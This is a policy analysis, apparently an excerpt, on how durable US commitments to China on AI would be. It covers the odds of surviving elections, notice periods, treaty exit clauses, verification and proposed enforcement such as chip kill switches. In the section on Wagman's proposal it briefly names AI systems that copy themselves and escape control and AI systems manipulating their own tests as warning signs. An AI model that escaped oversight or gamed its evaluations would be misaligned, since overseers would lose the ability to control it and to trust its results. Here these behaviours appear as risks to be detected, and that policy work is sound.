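| Declaration on military AI | February 2023 | Political commitment | No announced withdrawal |
| Company promises to Biden | July 2023 | Voluntary | Never formally ended |
| Executive order on AI | October 2023 | Domestic order | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Treaty, signed only | Not ratified |
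| Biden–Xi nuclear statement | November 2024 | Political commitment | Not disowned |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Political commitment | United States refused to sign |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Political commitment | One dialogue confirmed; channel's rules unpublished |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Signed by six companies |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | November 2026 | Spoken, as Bessent reports it | No published text |

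Only the executive order clearly ended because of the change of president, and it was also the only commitment that compelled American companies to do anything. The others formally remained in place, which suggests that an AI commitment has so far survived a change of party when it did not restrict anyone much. The pattern is tentative because there are so few cases, but it fits George W. Bush's choice of which treaty to leave.

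### Where the parties stand

On September 23, the day before the planned summit in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump asking him to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. They wanted human control over autonomous weapons and technical means of verifying compliance, and they asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they compared the task to the nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, in which the rivals agreed on ways to check each other.

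No Republican signed, and only a little over a third of the Senate's Democratic caucus did. Five days earlier, a group of House Democrats had written in favor of a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips. The two Democratic requests are compatible, since the United States limited technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. But Beijing regards the chip limits as hostile, so pursuing both at once would make a pact harder to reach.

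Trump and Bessent start from the competition with China. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent says that American laboratories must stay ahead because Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks. They think the dialogue can reduce the risk of accidents but should not slow American development. They argue, reasonably, that talks are easier for the stronger party. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

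Democrats and Republicans are closer on talking to China and on chips than on limits for American AI developers. A Democratic president would have little reason to close an incident channel that Democrats in Congress had asked for, and Trump could not easily blame the channel on Biden. But Trump revoked the restriction that Biden imposed on developers, and Democrats have proposed stronger ones.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) projected them to win between 251 and 268 of the 435 House seats. Congress cannot make a president negotiate with China, but it could pass laws on AI. The first candidates may include two bills on human judgment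 in military AI, which Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced in June 2026 and Congress had not passed by late November.

Trump could veto such laws. If everyone voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and between 22 and 39 in the House. Approving an AI treaty would also take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans.

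## What should a rival conclude about an American promise on AI?

Trump's term ends in January 2029. If he or a successor promised China to limit how American companies train advanced AI, Chinese officials would have to guess how many later presidents would keep the promise. American AI commitments so far provide little evidence, because almost none of them restrained anyone much. Earlier American withdrawals from international agreements provide more, but those agreements weren't about AI.

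### How many elections would it survive?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *p* be the chance that a presidential election brings in a president from the other party. That happened in 11 of the 19 elections from 1952 to 2024, so *p* is about 0.58. (In the missile example *p* stood for something else.) Let *q* be the chance that the new president then leaves the commitment. Each election ends the commitment with probability *pq*, so the chance that it survives *n* elections is

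(1 − *pq*)^*n*

| Chance that the new president leaves (*q*) | Survives one election | Survives two | Survives four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 35% | 13% |

A *q* of 0.1 suits a promise that requires neither Republicans nor Democrats to give up anything they want, such as the incident channel or the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons, while 0.7 suits a promise that one party makes over the other's objections and that restrains the country. Even 0.7 may be too low when a Republican president inherits such a promise from a Democrat. American participation in the Iran deal, both American memberships in the Paris Agreement and Biden's executive order on AI ended under the first Republican president to inherit them.

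A verified limit on AI training with some support in both parties would fall in between, and 0.5 is only a guess. The nine agreements compared earlier went through 29 changes of party, and only 6 of those changes led to a withdrawal, which suggests a lower figure. But several of the agreements restrained the United States very little.

In the missile example, the chance of the partner staying had to exceed three quarters if it could leave suddenly, but only one third if it gave notice. Over two elections, a promise with a *q* of 0.1 easily meets both thresholds, while one with a *q* of 0.7 barely meets the threshold for leaving with notice and misses the one for leaving suddenly. How exposed China would be on the day the United States left therefore matters as much as American politics.

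One of several reasons the figures are weak is that *p* is not constant. Since 1952, parties that had held the White House for one term have lost 3 of 10 elections, while parties that had held it for two or more terms have lost 8 of 9. In 2028 the Republicans will have held it for one term, which suggests a low *p*. But Trump cannot run again, and the only one of the ten elections after a single term without the sitting president on the ballot was 2024, which the Democrats lost.

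*q* also differs between the parties. Suppose that Democrats never leave an agreement they inherit, and that a Republican who replaces a Democrat leaves with probability 0.7. An agreement that Trump signed would then have a 77 percent chance of surviving the elections of 2028 and 2032, because it could end only if a Democrat won the first and a Republican won the second. An agreement that a Democrat signed in 2029 would have a 42 percent chance of surviving the next two elections. If the pattern holds, a Republican's promise to China would be likely to last longer, though Republicans have been less willing to offer limits on AI developers.

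The formula also assumes that commitments end only after elections, but the memorandum that Trump's government reached with Iran in June 2026 collapsed within weeks. A president can also stay in an agreement and stop cooperating, as Trump did with the Paris Agreement in 2025.

### Does the record carry over to AI?

The legal precedents apply almost completely to AI agreements. Congress has forbidden presidents to leave only one treaty, the one that created NATO. A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement, whatever its legal form, could use the same arguments that earlier presidents used to leave agreements on missiles and observation flights.

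Party politics has also affected American AI policy. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an article from the University of California, San Diego, describes how Washington moved from governing AI to deregulating it within a year. By the end of that year, even the international network of AI safety institutes had dropped the word "safety" from its name. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington as a threat to the current thaw with China. The parties agree more on competing with China, but that makes a joint limit on AI harder to reach.

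The best reason to expect the United States to withdraw from an AI agreement too is the incentive to race. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because it banned a technology in which the United States hoped to lead. The country has much more to gain from leading in AI, and a limit on training would forbid what Trump wants American companies to do.

One reason to doubt that the record applies to AI is that the treaties most like an AI pact lasted a long time. The ABM and INF treaties each stayed in force through seven presidential elections and ended under the winner of the eighth. If *q* is 0.5, a treaty has only a 9 percent chance of surviving seven elections, compared with 66 percent if *q* is 0.1. Two treaties are too few to establish that *q* is low, particularly since both had bipartisan support when the Senate approved them. But they do show that a rival should not expect every American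 promise to last only two years, as the Iran deal did.

A deal can also be worth making even if it ends. In the missile example, if each payoff covers one four-year term, B gains 2 per term while the deal holds (3 instead of 1) and loses 6 if A leaves without warning (−5 for one term instead of 1). A deal that ends at each election with probability *pq* lasts 1/(*pq*) terms on average, which is about 3.5 terms if *q* is 0.5 and 2.5 terms if *q* is 0.7. B's expected gains are then about 7 and 5, against a loss of 6, so the deal is worth signing only in the first case. This assumes that B values later terms as much as earlier ones.

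The 2,692 missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed under the INF Treaty did not come back for three decades. An AI limit would have a less lasting effect. It could give safety researchers more time, but if companies kept buying chips during the limit, they could quickly make up the lost progress once it ended.

Leaving could also hurt the state that leaves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone would lose from a race to build AI far smarter than people, because nobody knows how to control such a system. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt that race. If they are right, suppose a state racing alone gets 2 instead of 4, because it may lose control of what it builds. Each state then does best by holding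 back as long as the other does, so a president has no reason to leave.

So the disagreement over the record is partly a disagreement over how dangerous AI is. A president who feared losing control of AI would stay in a pact even if it were easy to leave, but a successor who thought the winner of the AI race would take everything would leave even if it were hard. A rival therefore cannot count on fear of AI to keep the United States in a pact.

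### What China has seen for itself

Schmidt argues that when a country leaves a treaty, the other members pull back but outsiders mostly do not. If so, the American exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement should have made China more wary than the end of the ABM and INF treaties did, because the first two were the only exits from agreements China was a party to.

These withdrawals cannot show China how the United States treats an arms control promise to it, because Washington has never made China one with binding limits. The ABM and INF treaties did protect China indirectly from American weapons, though the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement did not. Since those two treaties ended, Washington has ordered a missile shield against peer adversaries and sent Typhon launchers to the Philippines.

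China has also seen an American commitment on AI lapse without a formal withdrawal. In May 2024 the two governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes that meeting as making AI a standing item in their official talks. Yet Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's security studies center, notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that they held no second round for more than two years. The first eight months of that gap fell under Biden, and Washington may not be solely to blame, since talks need both governments.

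### What Chinese scholars say

The Chinese scholars who favor working with the United States on AI argue more from shared danger than from American reliability. Xiao takes mutual distrust for granted in the article's title. An editor's note to the Chinese version says that dialogue cannot end the rivalry but can manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep AI competition from leading to a crisis. Xiao also thinks the leading laboratories in both countries are moving closer on safety, and cites recent public remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai.

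A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on the May 2026 summit is similarly modest. It sees value in a common understanding of "bottom lines" and in continued talks, and treats an early settlement of the two governments' differences as unlikely. Both aims suit a government that expects the other's policy to change, because talks can stop and restart without leaving either country exposed.

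Other Chinese commentators want more than this. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, who considers the existing regional and bilateral AI agreements fragmented and less effective than they should be. It also reports that Xiao called in April 2025 for trust and cooperation between the two countries to address existential risks from AI. MIRI wants a US–China agreement and was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection cannot show how common such views are in China.

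Chinese doubts about Washington concern what the United States can deliver now as well as what the next president will do. Before the September summit, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own model companies. The Associated Press cites the post in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The post's condition served Beijing by putting the burden on Washington, but it identified a real gap. The White House accord is unenforceable, and a promise that the president cannot carry out is worth little even while he is in office.

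### What is six months' notice worth?

A lot can change in AI during a six-month notice period. Researchers often track progress by the task horizon, the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If horizons double every four months, they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, over six months. If a system could handle a two-hour task when a president gave notice, its successor could handle a task of almost six hours when the withdrawal took effect.

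At the same rate, horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7 over the three months' notice that New START required and eight over the year that the NATO treaty requires. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, they would grow by a factor of only 1.8 during six months' notice.

However, the task horizon is a poor measure of national power. It comes mostly from software tasks with a clear right answer, and it is based on a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for military use. It also leaves out how many copies of a system a country can run, which depends on its chips and electricity, and whether its companies and armed forces know how to use them. A rival cares most about the gap between the two countries, which shared progress does not change.

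The size of the American lead is a better guide. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A six-month notice period is therefore about as long as the lead.

Both countries would normally still be bound during a notice period, so neither could start a forbidden training run, but both could prepare for one. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a data center for leading AI models so far took about four months, while the fastest plan for one using a gigawatt of power would take 12. Six months' notice would give China time to finish the first kind but not the second. American export controls also keep China from buying the most advanced chips, so it would probably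 need longer than the United States to prepare for a race, and the same notice period would protect it less.

### Exit terms in two proposals

Two proposals for limiting AI development set out how a state could leave. Finke imagines a cap on the computing power used to train an AI model, with China and the NATO countries as members and some less capable states outside. Scher and colleagues drafted a broader agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt work toward superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict some research and supervise every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

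| Term | Training cap | Halt on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests |
| Notice period | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties of a state that leaves | None specified | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

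The notice periods differ because they protect different states. Finke worries that an outsider could suddenly get enough chips to match the members, who would then need to leave quickly to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would drop the exit clause. Finke's four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a colleague analyzed. Scher and colleagues worry about the member that leaves, and want a year's notice to make sure that it cannot build dangerous systems afterward.

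A Chinese negotiator would gain more from the longer period, since the United States would be more likely than China to leave in order to exploit a lead. An American negotiator who feared a secret project in a third country would prefer the shorter one.

Finke's five-year term has advantages for a rival that doubts the United States will keep its commitments. Any five-year period includes one presidential election, or occasionally two, and with a *q* of 0.5 an agreement has a 71 percent chance of surviving one election. China would know in advance when its obligations ended. Meanwhile, a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the pact or let it end.

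Finke also sees dangers in a fixed term. Companies that expect the cap to lapse can prepare to expand when it does, and opponents of the pact can organize around the renewal date. The term should not end close to an inauguration, as New START's original term did.

A fixed cap on computing also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what would take 243 (3⁵) times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Otherwise, the members would have to keep lowering the cap, and an unwilling government could refuse at each new negotiation.

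In Finke's scenario no member can physically stop another, so a great power's main reason to comply is that a violation would harm its reputation. Past withdrawals seem to have reduced later cooperation only modestly, so an AI pact that relied on reputation alone would not hold back a determined American president.

Scher and colleagues therefore try to deter states from leaving. Under their draft, a state that left would have to give up its large AI clusters. If it worked toward superintelligence, the other members could still take "protective actions" against it, including sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. In each of these cases, a stronger state attacked a weaker one. China would risk nuclear war by bombing data centers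 in Virginia, so the threat would be far more believable against a small country than against the United States.

The terms might also encourage cheating. A president who wanted to build a more powerful AI would gain little from a lawful exit if it meant losing his chips, so he might stay in the pact and break it secretly, or abandon it without notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

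They mention stronger devices that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. The members could also put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

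Such devices would work regardless of who was president or whether Congress had approved the agreement, because a president could not reactivate a disabled chip by sending a letter. They would serve the same purpose as Nasser Hadian's sealed centrifuges would have in the Iran deal, but with greater effect, since they would also punish the state that left. Governments might refuse them for the same reason, because the switch could also be used as a weapon in a dispute over Taiwan, and hackers might find a way to use it.

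### Can a pact work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries do not need trust or shared values to make a pact. She thinks they need only agree on which catastrophes to avoid, such as AI systems that copy themselves and escape control or that help someone make a biological weapon.

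She would have them agree on when to slow or stop AI development rather than on how fast it may proceed. They would choose early warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more attempts by AI systems to manipulate their own tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards were improving, certain kinds of development would have to slow or stop. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying makes sense.

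David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, said on Fox News in September 2026 that China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike Soviet compliance in the Cold War, Chinese compliance would be impossible to check. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on a week later did not test his claim, because neither requires inspections.

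The more a state can gain by cheating, the more reliable detection has to be. In the missile example, a state that keeps the bargain gets 3 and one that cheats undetected gets 4. If the other state catches it and rearms, both get 1. Let *d* be the chance of detection. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, which is less than 3 as long as *d* is above one third. Suppose instead that secretly getting ahead in AI is worth 20. Cheating is then worth 20(1 − *d*) + *d*, which is less than 3 only if *d* is above 17/19, or about 89 percent. Wagman's approach can work if the lead is worth a moderate amount or the penalties are heavy. If a lead in AI decides everything, as Trump's talk of winning implies, verification has to be almost perfect.

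The history of nuclear inspections is more encouraging than Sacks suggests. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. Under weaker systems, inspectors who focused on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then made the rules much stricter.

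Baker concludes that checking the training of large models on thousands of specialized chips could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons, if governments prepare. They would need secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets. They would also need to start with a limited system that they could expand later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

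Sacks is right about the present, because no such system exists. Scher and colleagues, who favor a pact, think that current tools for monitoring chips remotely probably have security holes. Until better tools exist, inspectors would have to be on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off. They also warn that verification gets harder the longer AI improves without a pact. Sacks's argument is therefore a reason to start building verification soon, but only weak evidence that it can never work.

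Some first steps do not depend on verification. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and could create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Bessent said on November 10 that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a first step toward Wagman's warning signs, because the two governments cannot agree on when to brake unless they measure danger in the same way.

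Neither Wagman's penalties for cheating nor the inspections that David Sacks doubts would stop a president from leaving openly. A pact that required countries to slow or stop AI development only when warning signs appeared would probably survive elections well, since it would impose almost no burden before then. But years of survival would not show that the pact would hold once a sign appeared. The president who then had to slow or stop development would be close to a very powerful technology and would have more reason to leave than any earlier president.

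Congress could make leaving the pact harder by passing a law that orders companies to stop when the agreed signs appear. A president who withdrew could still enforce the law weakly, but he would need Congress to repeal it. The law would also meet the Chinese demand that safety rules bind American companies first.
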